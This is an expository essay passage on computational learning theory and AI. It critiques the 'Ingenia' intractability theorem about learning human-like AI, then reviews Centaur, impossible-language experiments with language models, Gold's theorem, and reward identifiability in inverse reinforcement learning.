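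The proof concerns a fictional engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI from examples of human behaviour. Each example is a pair (s, b), where s is a situation and b is something a person did in it. A situation is a string of n bits, and a behaviour is a string of m bits. The pairs come from a distribution D, which describes what people may do in which situations. B is the set of all 2^m possible behaviours, and B_s is the smaller set that a person might show in situation s. For simplicity, B_s has the same size in every situation.

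Dr. Ingenia must find a program L_A, no longer than K, for an algorithm A that responds to situations. K stands for the memory available. The problem is called AI-by-Learning, and a method solves it if, with probability at least δ(n), the algorithm it returns satisfies

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

for a new situation s from the same distribution. The fraction |B_s|/|B| is the probability of hitting on a human-like behaviour by picking one at random. The functions δ(n) and ε(n) must be "non-negligible", which means that for large n each stays above 1/n^d for some fixed d.

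This standard is very low. Suppose there are only two possible behaviours, one of them is human-like in each situation, n is 100, and δ and ε are both 1/n. A method then succeeds even if it returns a useless program 99 times out of 100 and otherwise returns one that is right 51% of the time.

The other conditions are generous too. Dr. Ingenia's data contain no errors or irrelevant details, and the engineer may use any learning method, including ones not yet invented. Van Rooij and colleagues assume that some computation generates human behaviour, so a suitable algorithm exists. They also assume that all the candidate algorithms are fast, so the difficulty can't come from running them. They argue that if the problem is intractable even under these conditions, the messier problem that real engineers face must be at least as hard.

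### From Perfect-vs-Chance to the Ingenia theorem

The proof takes its hardness from another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. The input is a number k and a source of random pairs (x, y), where x is a string of n bits and y is a single bit. One of two things is guaranteed to be true:

- **Perfect:** some efficient program of size at most k predicts y from x without error.
- **Chance:** no program of size at most k, however slow, is right with probability above 1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1−c)), where c is a constant between 0 and 1.

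The task is to determine which case holds. If c is 1/2 and n is 10,000, the best possible advantage over guessing in the chance case is 2^(−100), or about 10^(−30), which is too small to detect with any feasible number of samples.

The two cases are very different, but a perfect program may be hard to find among roughly 2^k candidates. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from a 2022 theorem by Shuichi Hirahara that Perfect-vs-Chance is NP-hard. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and an NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in that class. A fast algorithm for Perfect-vs-Chance would therefore yield fast algorithms for every problem in NP. Most theorists think this is impossible, though nobody had proved it by mid-2026.

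The Ingenia theorem states that AI-by-Learning is intractable as well. The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that some fast learning method M solves AI-by-Learning. The following procedure would then solve Perfect-vs-Chance:

1. Treat each x as a situation and each y as the behaviour, and set K = k. There are two possible behaviours and one is correct, so chance is 1/2.
2. Run M on samples from the source. It returns a program of size at most k.
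3. Try this program on fresh samples and count how often it is right.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, and keep the program with the best score.
5. If the best program clearly beats chance, answer "perfect". Otherwise answer "chance".

In the perfect case a good program exists, so each run of M has probability at least δ of finding one that beats chance. If δ is 0.01, 500 runs include at least one success 99.3% of the time. If ε is also 0.01, a few hundred thousand fresh samples for each program are enough to tell 51% from 50%. In the chance case, M can only return programs within the size limit, and none of those does noticeably better than guessing. So the procedure almost always gives the right answer, and it is fast if M is fast. Under the usual assumption about NP, no fast procedure for Perfect-vs-Chance exists, so no fast M can exist.

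The theorem rules out a fast way to find the program that the examples determine. Van Rooij and colleagues also write that scaling up would take astronomical amounts of resources "such as time and number of samples", but the reduction doesn't establish that the number of samples must be astronomical. In the two-behaviour version that the proof uses, the finite-class bound applies, so a modest number of examples is enough.

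### "Decoys"

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that engineers may succeed in trivially simple situations, where n is small, but that performance "cannot scale up" to situations of real-world complexity. They argue that every system a company releases comes from a fast procedure or a slow one cut short, so it must fail to meet even the theorem's low standard, however impressive it looks. They call such systems "decoys" and predict that any apparent likeness to people will disappear under rigorous testing. They consider it astronomically unlikely that anything like a human mind will be built within "the next few decades or so".

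They apply the same conclusion to single capacities such as language, reasoning and perception, saying that each already has to deal with an unlimited range of situations. They also argue that engineers could not build a mind piece by piece, because a feasible way to make all the pieces and put them together would be a feasible way to make the whole, which the theorem rules out.

Some of these conclusions would not follow even if the theorem applied to people. Van Rooij and colleagues say that AI will remain wrong in "exponentially many situations", but the number of errors can be exponential while the error rate is tiny. About 10³⁰ situations can be described with 100 bits, so a program that errs on one in a million of them is wrong in about 10²⁴. The date doesn't follow either, because NP-hardness describes how difficulty grows as n increases without limit. It doesn't determine the n at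 which a problem becomes infeasible in practice, let alone the year in which engineers will get stuck.

### Two distributions with the same name

The more basic objection is that the theorem isn't about people. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that D is the distribution of human behaviour when van Rooij and colleagues introduce Dr. Ingenia, but in the proof it is any distribution that a fast program can sample from.

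The trouble is in step 2 of the reduction, which runs M on data from Perfect-vs-Chance. Van Rooij and colleagues acknowledge that Perfect-vs-Chance has no special connection to human cognition. A method that learns human behaviour might well fail on such data, and then the procedure would give wrong answers and there would be no contradiction. Their appendix avoids this by requiring M to work "regardless of the distribution". With that requirement the reduction is valid, but AI-by-Learning becomes the problem of learning any efficiently computable function from examples. As Guerzhoy notes, it has been well known since Valiant's work in the 1980s that this can't be done in general.

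The proof establishes that for every fast learner there is some distribution on which it fails. To show that human-like AI cannot be learned from data, it would have to establish that every fast learner fails on the human distribution. The same gap undermines the argument from generous conditions. Clean data make Dr. Ingenia's task easier than the real one, but having to handle every possible distribution may make it much harder, so the theorem gives no lower bound on the difficulty of the real task.

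Guerzhoy illustrates the gap by applying the proof to ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. If we replace "situation" with "photograph" and "behaviour" with "label", every step still holds, because the only fact the proof uses about D is that a fast program can sample from it. The proof would then show that no feasible method can learn to classify ImageNet photographs, but a neural network learned to do so in 2012.

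Guerzhoy's other example is deciding whether the average brightness of an image is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. The theorem implies that this task is intractable too, but it is plainly easy to learn. By the finite-class bound, a learner that averages the pixels and tries 256 possible cut-offs needs about 86 examples for 90% accuracy with 95% confidence. A defender could say of ImageNet that engineers somehow succeeded at an intractable task, or that it is a single problem of fixed size. Neither reply works here, because the brightness task is easy and is defined for images of any size.

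The mistake is familiar from SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values for variables that satisfy a list of conditions. SAT is NP-complete, meaning that it is NP-hard and belongs to NP, but this doesn't make every list of conditions hard. If no condition involves more than two variables, a case called 2-SAT, a fast method always works. For example, "x or y" means that if x is false then y must be true, and a computer can follow chains of such implications until it finds a solution or a contradiction. According to Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), a post on a blog about the theory of computation, AI and other advances have already brought most of the practical benefits expected if P equalled NP, while codes remain unbroken.

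In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026), Guerzhoy finds that many sceptical arguments about language models are claims about learnability, even when they seem to be about what a model can represent or what any computer can compute. The Ingenia theorem is a clear case, because van Rooij and colleagues accept that a suitable program exists but deny that anyone could find it by learning. Since they wrote their argument as a proof, it was possible to identify the exact step where it fails.

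### What a repaired proof would need

Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that human behaviour is learnable, and leaves open whether there could be a better proof that it isn't. But there are three barriers to such a proof.

A proof about human behaviour needs a mathematical description of human behaviour. Requiring only that the distribution be easy to sample from is far too weak, since this allows distributions full of ungrammatical strings that no person would produce. The real distribution has a great deal of structure. Recorded chess moves, for example, obey the rules of chess. Nobody has proved that human behaviour is nonetheless close enough to arbitrary for the theorem to apply, and such a proof would be a remarkable result.

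Another way to repair the proof would be to look for a part of human behaviour that is provably unlearnable. People can encrypt a message by hand, and a good cipher is unlearnable for anyone without the key. But people have limited working memory and usually encrypt on paper. If the data include this written working, the learning problem may become easy, just as it did for parity. If the data leave out both the working and the key, prediction is impossible. Guerzhoy's example is the one-time pad, a cipher that uses a fresh random key for every message, but failing to predict its output is not a meaningful flaw in a model of human behaviour. A repaired proof would have to show that the unlearnable part is something we care about.

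The third barrier is inductive bias. The 2012 network succeeded on ImageNet partly because its architecture suited images. Researchers may never find equally good biases for human behaviour in general, but a proof would have to show that none exist.

A further difficulty is that, in complexity theory, a problem counts as easy if a fast algorithm for it exists, even if nobody knows what that algorithm is. If some fixed program generates human behaviour, as van Rooij and colleagues assume, then there is a very fast "learner" that ignores its data and prints that program. So no theorem of this type can show that a single fixed target is hard to learn. The theorem would have to show that no fast learner can handle every member of an unlimited family of targets, such as all possible minds or all the tasks that a person could take on.

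Children are evidence against the broader claim that human-like cognition is infeasible to produce. A child becomes a competent adult in about twenty years, partly by observing other people. If the mind is a computer, this development is a computation that evidently finishes in a feasible time. The child starts with biases supplied by evolution, but how evolution found them still needs explaining. Guerzhoy makes a related argument that if producing creatures with human-level language is intractable, then either P equals NP or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. This is a good argument against the broad claim but a weaker one against the theorem, since evolution had no fixed record of human behaviour to match.

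### Domain-general cognition as a defence

The best reply van Rooij and colleagues could give is that human cognition is domain-general. A person can play chess, work out why their opponent has left the room angrily, and later use the episode in a novel. Classifying photographs is a narrow task with a fixed set of answers, so a defender could say that we learn little from success at it. With pen and paper, a person can in principle carry out any computation, so human behaviour would seem to include the hard functions that the proof needs.

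The proof itself doesn't use domain generality, however. Van Rooij and colleagues require Dr. Ingenia's programming language to be reasonably expressive, but this is a condition on the candidate programs, not on the distribution D. The defence therefore adds the premise that the hard functions occur in human behaviour often enough to matter.

This premise would have to be extremely strong, because AI-by-Learning measures success on average. Suppose again that there are two possible behaviours. A program that guesses at random in 98% of situations but is always right in the other 2% has an overall accuracy of 0.98 × 0.5 + 0.02 = 51%, which is enough when ε is 0.01. For the theorem's conclusion to hold for people, human behaviour would have to be unpredictable in almost all situations. It clearly isn't, since people mostly return greetings, stop at red lights and give their own name when asked.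 Van Rooij and colleagues chose this low threshold to make their theorem stronger. It does so for arbitrary distributions, but it makes the conclusion much harder to believe for the human distribution.

A defender could set a higher standard for human-like AI and claim only that no feasible method will match people in nearly every situation, including strange and difficult ones. That claim is more plausible, but it isn't the one in the theorem, and a proof of it would face the same three barriers.

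Van Rooij and colleagues have a stronger case when they criticise the idea that human-level AI is inevitable. They argue that anyone who claims this needs a feasible procedure that provably finds such an AI, and Guerzhoy agrees that nobody has proved AGI to be inevitable. But people can have good reason to expect an engineering project to succeed without having proved that it will. For example, nobody had proved in advance that a network would learn to classify ImageNet.

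A journal version of Guerzhoy's critique was published in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that had published the theorem. In June of that year, van Rooij and Guest's *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence* again presented the theorem as showing that training AI systems to human-level cognition is intractable, without discussing the critique.

### Centaur and the prediction of human choices

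The closest real counterpart to Dr. Ingenia's project is Centaur, a language model that Binz and colleagues described in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025). They collected data from 160 psychology experiments on gambling, memory, learning from feedback and similar topics, with more than 60,000 participants and over ten million choices. They wrote out each participant's session as text, including the instructions, what the participant saw and what the participant chose. Then they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model made by Meta, by training it further on this text to predict the choices.

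Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on data from participants it had not been trained on. It predicted their choices better than the original Llama model did, and in nearly every experiment it also beat the specialised models that psychologists had designed for the task. It still predicted well when the researchers changed the cover story of a familiar task or added an option to another, and on logical reasoning problems, which the training data did not include.

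In the notation of AI-by-Learning, s is the session so far and b is the participant's next choice. Centaur easily exceeds the theorem's threshold on this distribution. Success on a single distribution can't contradict the theorem, but this result is evidence that people's behavior in such experiments isn't the kind of data on which every fast learner must fail.

Van Rooij and Guest don't mention Centaur by name, but they allow in a footnote that AI systems may predict or mimic people on "well-circumscribed tasks". They deny, however, that this could ever extend to human cognition in general. Choosing between two gambles in a laboratory is a task, whereas decision-making is a capacity people use in all sorts of situations, so a model of the task is not a theory of the capacity. They also argue that prediction isn't explanation. People had accurate tide tables long before anyone knew that the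 moon's gravity causes tides, and a model that predicts choices could likewise fail to explain why people make them. This is a fair criticism of Centaur as a theory of the mind, but it doesn't affect whether human behaviour can be learned in the theorem's sense, which only requires a program to produce human-like outputs.

Other critics have tested whether Centaur behaves like a person when the materials change. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues found that it could recall up to 256 digits in a short-term memory test, where people typically recall about seven. Liu and Ding replaced some tasks' instructions with an instruction to always give the same answer. Centaur often still predicted the choices participants had made under the original instructions, whereas a person would have followed the new ones. This suggests that Centaur relies partly on regularities in the transcripts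 that have little to do with understanding the task. Centaur does predict held-out participants accurately, but their sessions closely resemble those it was trained on.

### Capability and human-likeness

Van Rooij has continued to predict what AI will be able to do. In *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*, Radboud University's press release for the June 2026 article, van Rooij says that AI systems can never be trained well enough to reach human-level cognition, and that even with astronomical resources companies "won't even be able to get close".

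Whether the record of 2025 and 2026 counts against the prediction depends on what "human-level" means. If it means the ability to do difficult intellectual work, the record does count against it. AI systems now produce original mathematical proofs, and they have improved enormously on the kinds of problem they should have failed at if performance could not scale up. One could still say that n is small in these problems, but unless someone specifies in advance what counts as large, no result could show the prediction to be wrong.

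In AI-by-Learning, an output counts as correct only if a person might produce it in that situation. A proof that no human would have found is therefore an error, and so is recalling 256 digits. This means a system can become less human-like while becoming more capable. Van Rooij and colleagues write of human-like or human-level cognition as though the two occurred together, but their formal problem covers only human-likeness, and most of the evidence about recent progress concerns capability.

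The evidence on likeness is mixed, as Centaur shows. *Six misconceptions about large language models* treats "LLMs think like humans" and "LLMs do not understand anything" as opposite errors. Current models generalise systematically and reason in several steps within bounded domains, but they have no body, don't learn continuously from experience, and lack the kind of stable internal state that human-like understanding would require. Van Rooij and colleagues may therefore be right that careful tests will continue to reveal differences between models and people. But those differences need not be due to computational intractability, since a system with a different kind of body, memory and training would probably differ from people anyway.

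### Replacing behaviour with value judgements

The theorem can also be restated for human values by letting s be a description of a situation, b a verdict such as "acceptable" or "wrong", and B_s the set of verdicts that people would give. The proof is unchanged. It shows that for every fast learner there is some easily sampled distribution of situations and verdicts on which the learner does no better than chance, but not that human verdicts follow such a distribution. The same proof would apply if the "verdict" were whether the description contains an even number of words, which a learner that counts words could learn from a few examples.

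With only two verdicts, the restated theorem cannot represent moral disagreement. B_s must be smaller than B, so exactly one verdict is human-like in each case. If half of the population thinks an act is wrong and half disagrees, both verdicts are human-like and the case falls outside the formal problem. A richer set of verdicts would fix this. For instance, it could include the proportion of people who would condemn the act. The learner would then predict the spread of opinion rather than a single right answer.

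If human value judgements were hard in the theorem's sense, no feasible method could predict them even slightly better than chance, which is clearly false of ordinary cases. But predicting them slightly better than chance is not enough, because a system that agreed with people 51% of the time would be useless as a guide to what they value. It is still an open question whether a model can get nearly all verdicts right, including those in unfamiliar situations where much is at stake. Neither the theorem nor its failure to apply to people is evidence either way.

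Replacing behaviour with verdicts also changes what success would mean for safety. People lie, cheat and take revenge, so a perfect solution to the original AI-by-Learning problem would sometimes do these things too. A perfect solution to the restated problem would correctly predict that people condemn these acts, but it might not have human values itself.

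## Whether language models share human limits on which languages can be learned

Researchers have compared people and neural networks more closely on language than on any other capacity. Current models write fluent English, so a network can evidently represent the language and training can get close to it. It is less clear whether models learn language the way children do. Linguists have studied this by asking which languages each kind of learner fails to learn. The formal side of the debate goes back to a 1967 theorem by E. Mark Gold.

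### Gold's theorem and the poverty of the stimulus

Gold treated a language as a set of strings. A teacher presents strings from the language one at a time, in any order and possibly with repeats, as long as every string eventually appears. After each string, the learner guesses which language it is. The learner identifies the language in the limit if it makes only finitely many wrong guesses and then always guesses the right language. It need not know that its guess is right. Gold proved that no learner can do this for every language in a class that contains all the finite languages and at least one infinite language.

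Let L₁ contain only the string a, let L₂ contain a and aa, and so on, and let L∞ contain every string of a's. Suppose a learner can identify each of the finite languages. The teacher repeats a until the learner guesses L₁, which must happen eventually because a, a, a, … is a complete presentation of L₁. The teacher then adds aa and repeats both strings until the learner guesses L₂, then adds aaa, and continues forever. Every string of a's eventually appears, so this is a valid presentation of L∞, but the learner changes its guess infinitely many times. A learner that can identify all the finite languages therefore fails on the infinite one.

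The difficulty disappears if the teacher also presents strings that are not in the language and labels them as such. The learner can then guess L∞ until it hears that, say, aaaa is not allowed.

People rarely tell children which strings are not sentences, yet children learn roughly the grammar of those around them. According to the argument from the poverty of the stimulus, they must therefore start with restrictions on the grammars they consider, which Noam Chomsky calls universal grammar. English questions are the usual example. A child who hears "The dog is hungry" and "Is the dog hungry?" could infer either that the first "is" moves to the front or that the "is" of the main clause does. The first rule would wrongly turn "The dog that is barking is hungry" into "Is the dog that barking is hungry?" According to the argument, children hear too few sentences of this kind to rule out the first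 rule, but they follow the second.

### What random examples change

The teacher in Gold's proof chooses each string by watching the learner's guesses, which parents don't do. Suppose instead that speakers of L∞ produce a string of n a's at random with probability 1/2ⁿ. Seven-eighths of their strings then have at most three a's, and the probability that 50 strings are all that short is (7/8)⁵⁰, or about 1 in 800. When examples are random, the absence of a string is evidence that the language doesn't contain it, so a learner who hears 50 strings, none longer than aaa, can reasonably conclude that the language is L₃, even though nobody has said that aaaa is wrong.

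This works only if the learner knows something about how often speakers use each string. If speakers of L∞ went beyond three a's once in a million strings, 50 examples would provide almost no evidence about whether longer strings were allowed. But a learner that guessed L₃ would then almost never make an error, so it would succeed by the standard of PAC learning. Gold required the learner to identify the exact language for every possible order of presentation, so the theorem is a worst-case result about identifiability. It shows that a learner needs some restriction or preference, but not that this must be innate, specific to language or absolute.

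Futrell and Mahowald's *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) replies to 25 commentaries on their earlier article about what language models can teach linguists. They argue that large neural networks have softer preferences, in which many weak constraints make some solutions easier to reach without ruling out the others. They cite the question rule as an example. Recurrent networks trained to turn statements into questions learned to move the first "is", but by changing the training objective, Ahuja and colleagues got language models to learn the main-clause rule from the same data. The data fit both rules, so the choice between them depended on the learner's inductive bias, though nobody had built a grammar into the learner.

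### Impossible languages

In 2023 Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull wrote in the *New York Times* that programs like ChatGPT learn "humanly possible and humanly impossible languages with equal facility". An impossible language is one that no child could acquire in the normal way, such as one whose grammar depends on counting words. If this claim were true, we could learn nothing about why human languages are as they are from a model's success with English, since the model would have learned an impossible language just as well. The article linked to an experiment in which Jeff Mitchell and Jeffrey Bowers found that recurrent networks could learn to make verbs agree with their subjects even in partly reversed sentences.

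In *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) tested the charge on a transformer. They made several altered versions of an English corpus designed to resemble a child's input, then trained GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with about 124 million weights, from scratch five times on each. Some versions shuffled the words, either randomly or by a fixed rule. Under one rule, the new order depended only on sentence length, so all five-word sentences followed one permutation and all six-word sentences another. Other versions reversed all or part of each sentence. In the counting versions, the marker that shows whether a verb is singular or plural came four words after the verb instead of directly after it.

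They measured learning by perplexity, which reflects how uncertain a model is about the next word. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as unsure, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words. Ordinary English had the lowest perplexity in every comparison. Random shuffles had the highest, followed by length-based shuffles. The reversed and counting languages had perplexities only slightly higher than English. GPT-2 learned to put the verb marker four words late, though less reliably than in the normal position. It carried information about the subject through its layers in much the same way in both cases.

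Bowers and Mitchell (2025), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, reply that GPT-2 had real difficulty only with languages that were random or needlessly complicated, and that it learned several others almost as easily as English. Futrell and Mahowald, who co-wrote the GPT-2 study, answer that every impossible version was harder than English. Both descriptions are accurate, but the size of the differences matters more than their direction.

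A random shuffle is also a poor test of bias because it adds noise that no learner, human or machine, could predict. A ten-word sentence has 10! ≈ 3.6 million possible orders, so shuffling it can add up to 21.8 bits of noise, or 2.2 bits per word, which is enough to multiply perplexity by as much as 4.5. The length-based shuffle is more informative because it is reversible. A learner that had worked out the rule would find the shuffled sentences exactly as predictable as the originals, so GPT-2's higher perplexity must come from the way it learns or from a lack of data. But GPT-2 has to work out a separate permutation for each sentence length, and almost any sensible learner would find that harder than English.

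### More languages and larger models

Later studies extended the test beyond English, with conflicting results. Yang, Aoyama and colleagues (2025), in *Anything Goes?*, trained GPT-2 small on translations of the same sentences into 12 languages (about ten million words in English). In 11 of the 12, the real language had lower mean perplexity than all of its shuffled and reversed versions throughout training. The exception was Italian, where swapping neighbouring words made no significant difference. When they pooled the languages, the separation was only partial. Real Russian, Turkish and Arabic all had higher perplexity than English shuffled in groups of three. A classifier that used perplexity to tell real from impossible languages achieved an F1 score of 0.75, where 1 is perfect.

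Yang and colleagues also rearranged noun phrases into orders that no known language uses, such as "books three the interesting". Measured by perplexity, GPT-2 learned these as easily as orders that do occur. But when they compared the probabilities that trained models assigned to two word orders, models trained on the unattested orders generalised less well.

Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, found that language models did not consistently learn real languages more easily than altered versions. Across nine languages and six alterations, the real language was easier to learn in 28 of 54 comparisons, about what chance would produce (p = 0.892). Swapping neighbouring words made learning harder in eight of the nine languages, but reversing whole sentences did so in only two.

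Counting wins in this way treats a tiny difference like a large one. Some of the alterations were also slight, such as swapping the first and third words of each sentence. The training set-up differed from the earlier studies too, including in how it split text into words and scheduled learning rates. Ziv and colleagues acknowledge that such choices could change the results, but argue that a measure of human-like bias shouldn't be so sensitive to them. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026), by contrast, reports that GPT-2's final loss was more than twice as high on reversed sentences as on natural ones, though with a single run per condition. If GPT-2 has a preference for human languages, it is weak enough for ordinary engineering choices to hide or reverse it.

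Larger models seem to have even less trouble with impossible languages. *Scaling Makes It Possible* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-2 with two newer model families, Meta's Llama 3.2 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5. The table shows how much higher perplexity was on each altered version of English than on the matching control.

| Alteration | GPT-2 | Llama 3.2, 3 billion weights | Qwen2.5, 14 billion weights |
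|---|---|---|---|
| Random shuffle | +83.9% | +91.8% | +39.3% |
| Shuffle by sentence length | +58.3% | +36.6% | +17.0% |
| Even-numbered words first, then odd | +30.3% | +15.0% | +10.1% |
| Partial reversal | +9.9% | +6.9% | +2.9% |
| Full reversal | +1.1% | −0.5% | not reported |
| Verb marker four words late | +32.9% | +13.2% | +1.2% |

Jia and colleagues conclude that scale makes impossible languages learnable, because larger models rely more on meaning and less on grammar. The evidence that scale is the cause is weaker than the table makes it look. The Llama and Qwen models had already been trained on trillions of words of ordinary text before Jia and colleagues fine-tuned them on the altered sentences, so the experiment is more like teaching a code to someone who already knows English than raising a child in an impossible language. Within the Qwen family, size also made little difference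 to the length-based shuffle. The gap was 21.8% for the smallest model, which has half a billion weights, 22.5% for a model fourteen times as large, and 17.0% for the largest.

A cleaner experiment suggests that any such bias affects how fast a model learns more than how well it eventually learns. Kallini and colleagues had proposed that GPT-2 learns languages more easily when nearby words predict each other, a property called information locality. *Informational Antilocality and the Locality Bias in LLMs* (McInnerney, Storks and colleagues, 2026) tested this with artificial languages of six symbols, in which the previous k symbols don't help predict the next one. Each language had a control with the same symbols in a more local order, so both were equally predictable for a perfect learner. GPT-2 came within 1% of the best possible score for every k from 1 to 8, but it took longer than on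 the controls, and the delay generally grew with k. The bias therefore made little difference given enough training, but it could determine what a model manages to learn with little data or time.

### The amount of text a child hears

Children learn from far less data than current models. Yang and colleagues equate ten million words with a child's first two to five years of input. Jia and colleagues report that the Llama models in their study were trained on 9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and the Qwen models on 18 trillion, roughly a million times as much. Bowers and Mitchell also use this difference to support their case. They argue that if innate restrictions make children fast learners and also stop them from learning certain languages, a learner without those restrictions should learn slowly but be able to learn those languages too. This is how they describe language models.

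But the comparison overstates how much text a model needs to learn grammar. Companies use trillions of tokens because they also want models to know facts, write code and handle many languages. The GPT-2 models in these experiments learned a good deal of English from a corpus on the scale of a child's input. Hosseini, Schrimpf and colleagues (2024) found in *Artificial Neural Network Language Models Predict Human Brain Responses to Language* that models still predict activity in people's brains after a developmentally realistic amount of training. Children also see what people are talking about and can take part in the conversation, so a word count leaves out much of what they learn from. Futrell and Mahowald accept that it would be informative if some structures could not be learned from a human-sized amount of data.

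### Giving a network a more human bias

If networks lack a bias they need, researchers can try to supply it. In *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, McCoy and Griffiths (2023; published in *Nature Communications* in 2025) drew thousands of artificial languages from a symbolic model that assigns high probability to languages with short definitions. For each language, they trained a copy of a recurrent network on a few sentences and tested it on others, then adjusted the original network's starting weights so that the next copy would learn faster. This process, called meta-learning, produces starting weights from which new languages should be easy to learn.

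They then tested the network on 56 artificial languages it had not seen. It needed about as many examples as a Bayesian learner that uses the symbolic prior directly, while an ordinary network with the same architecture needed about ten times as many. It took at most two and a half minutes per language, while the Bayesian learner took up to seven days. On 8.5 million words of parents' speech to their children, it handled recursion better than the ordinary network did.

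In *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors"*, Well, Tarshish and colleagues (2026) argue that the network acquired a good starting point rather than a prior, and that training can move it away from that point. McCoy and Griffiths stopped training after 6 to 15 passes through the data when the network was learning from 10 or 100 examples. When Well and colleagues trained it for longer, it performed worse on new strings, most clearly in languages with many possible strings. A Bayesian learner would normally resist such overfitting, because its prior continues to penalize needlessly complicated hypotheses.

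The original evaluation also covered only the 25 most frequent strings in each language. Well and colleagues tested longer strings in the language AnBn, where n A's must be followed by exactly n B's. After training on 1,000 examples, none with n above 16, the network could tell where a string should end up to n = 38 and failed at every larger n. With 100,000 examples, it succeeded only up to n = 45. The architecture can represent the counting rule, but the network did not learn it.

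How serious this is depends on the standard. In the training distribution, a string has n above 38 with probability (2/3)³⁸, or about one in five million. The network's errors about where strings end are therefore negligible by the PAC standard, though Well and colleagues found that its probabilities were also somewhat off. By Gold's standard, it has learned the wrong language. A person who had understood the rule would apply it to 39 A's too, though they might lose count.

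Another approach is to restrict the learner's memory. Kallini and Potts (2025), in *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible natural languages*, point out that transformers effectively have perfect recall of long passages, and suggest that weakening this recall might produce a more human preference for local structure. El-Naggar, Kuribayashi and Briscoe (2026), in *Typological Alignment of Stack-Based Language Models on Mildly Context-Sensitive Artificial Languages*, provide some support for this. They built 32 artificial languages that differed only in word order, trained small models on sentences of three to eight words, and tested whether the models handled longer sentences better in the word orders most common among real languages.

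Some of the models had a stack, a memory that returns the most recently stored item first, which suits phrases nested within phrases. A simple recurrent network with a stack that blends alternative analyses of a sentence did best. It had the lowest perplexity on average, and it did significantly better on more common word orders on six of the seven test sets, while the plain transformer did so on only one. Giving the recurrent network a more expressive stack, which keeps the analyses separate and can in theory handle every context-free language, made it match real languages less well.

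So the more expressive architecture did not learn in the most human-like way. But training was less stable with the more expressive stack, and El-Naggar and colleagues acknowledge that noise could explain its poor results. The plain recurrent network, which has no stack, also favoured common word orders on five of the seven test sets. The difference from transformers may therefore come more from reading a sentence one word at a time than from the stack.

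### Human-like output without a human-like bias

Bowers and Mitchell treat a model's success on impossible languages as refuting the claim that models share human limits, and its failures as uninteresting. They argue from the no-free-lunch theorems that any learner must do badly on some languages. That is true, but the theorems don't imply that the languages a model learns poorly will be the ones people don't speak. If a model reliably learned real languages more easily than equally predictable alternatives, that would be evidence of a bias shared with humans. Models don't show this advantage reliably, which is a problem for those who claim they share human limits.

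Futrell and Mahowald question whether people meet the standard that critics set for models. In a 2003 experiment by Musso and colleagues, adults learned an impossible variant of Italian about as quickly and accurately as the real language. Critics reply that the adults used different brain regions for it, which suggests that they were solving a puzzle rather than acquiring a language. Raising children on an impossible language could settle the matter, but it would be unethical. The main evidence for human limits is therefore that certain kinds of language don't exist, but Ziv and colleagues note that history and the demands of communication also affect which languages exist.

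The two sides are partly asking different things of a model. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) distinguishes models of linguistic performance, of competence and of acquisition. A system could model performance well, producing sentences just as people do, and still be a poor model of how a child acquires grammar. Enough text will lead learners with quite different biases to agree on nearly all common sentences. Their biases show when data are scarce or when a new case goes beyond the examples, as with the main-clause questions and the long AnBn strings. A high score on ordinary text is therefore weak evidence that a model will extend what it has learned as a person would.

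## Inferring what people value from what they do

Even if a model correctly predicted what each person would do in any situation, it might not identify what they wanted, because different wants can lead to the same actions. This is a problem of identifiability, so neither a larger network nor more data about behaviour solves it.

### One pattern of behaviour, many rewards

In reinforcement learning, a designer supplies a reward function, which scores what happens, and the system learns behaviour that earns a high total score. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to recover the reward function from behaviour. It can work well in practice. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a project by Barnes and colleagues that inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved route quality by 16–24%.

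Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, noted that a large set of reward functions usually fits the same observed behaviour, a problem they called degeneracy. At the extreme, a reward that is the same everywhere makes every action optimal, so it is consistent with any behaviour.

Researchers often assume that people are noisily rational, meaning that they choose better options more often but not always. The frequency of a choice then shows how strongly the person favours it. Suppose someone decides each morning whether to go for a run. Let x be how much they enjoy the run itself, compared with staying in, and let y be the benefit they feel the next day. Let γ, the discount factor, be the weight they give to tomorrow relative to today. With a standard amount of noise, the log-odds of running are x + γy. If γ is 0.9 and the person runs on 87% of mornings,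 then

x + 0.9y = 1.9

This person may like running and benefit from it (x = 1, y = 1), or may dislike running and do it only for the benefit (x = −0.8, y = 3). We get only this one equation, however many mornings we watch.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out how much remains open in general. With n states and k actions, the reward function has nk unknown numbers. Behaviour fixes only n(k − 1) of them, since the probabilities of the actions in each state must add up to 1. The remaining n numbers can be any assignment of long-term value to the states. Equivalently, we can pick any function h of the states and replace the reward r(s, a) with

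r(s, a) + γE[h(s′)] − h(s)

where s′ is the next state and E is the average over what it might be. The agent collects a bonus when it enters a state and pays it back when it leaves, so its behaviour doesn't change. But Rawat and Rust warn that such rewards can lead to different behaviour when circumstances change. If a pill provided the next-day benefit of a run, the person who dislikes running would stop and the other would carry on.

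### Other environments and other discount rates

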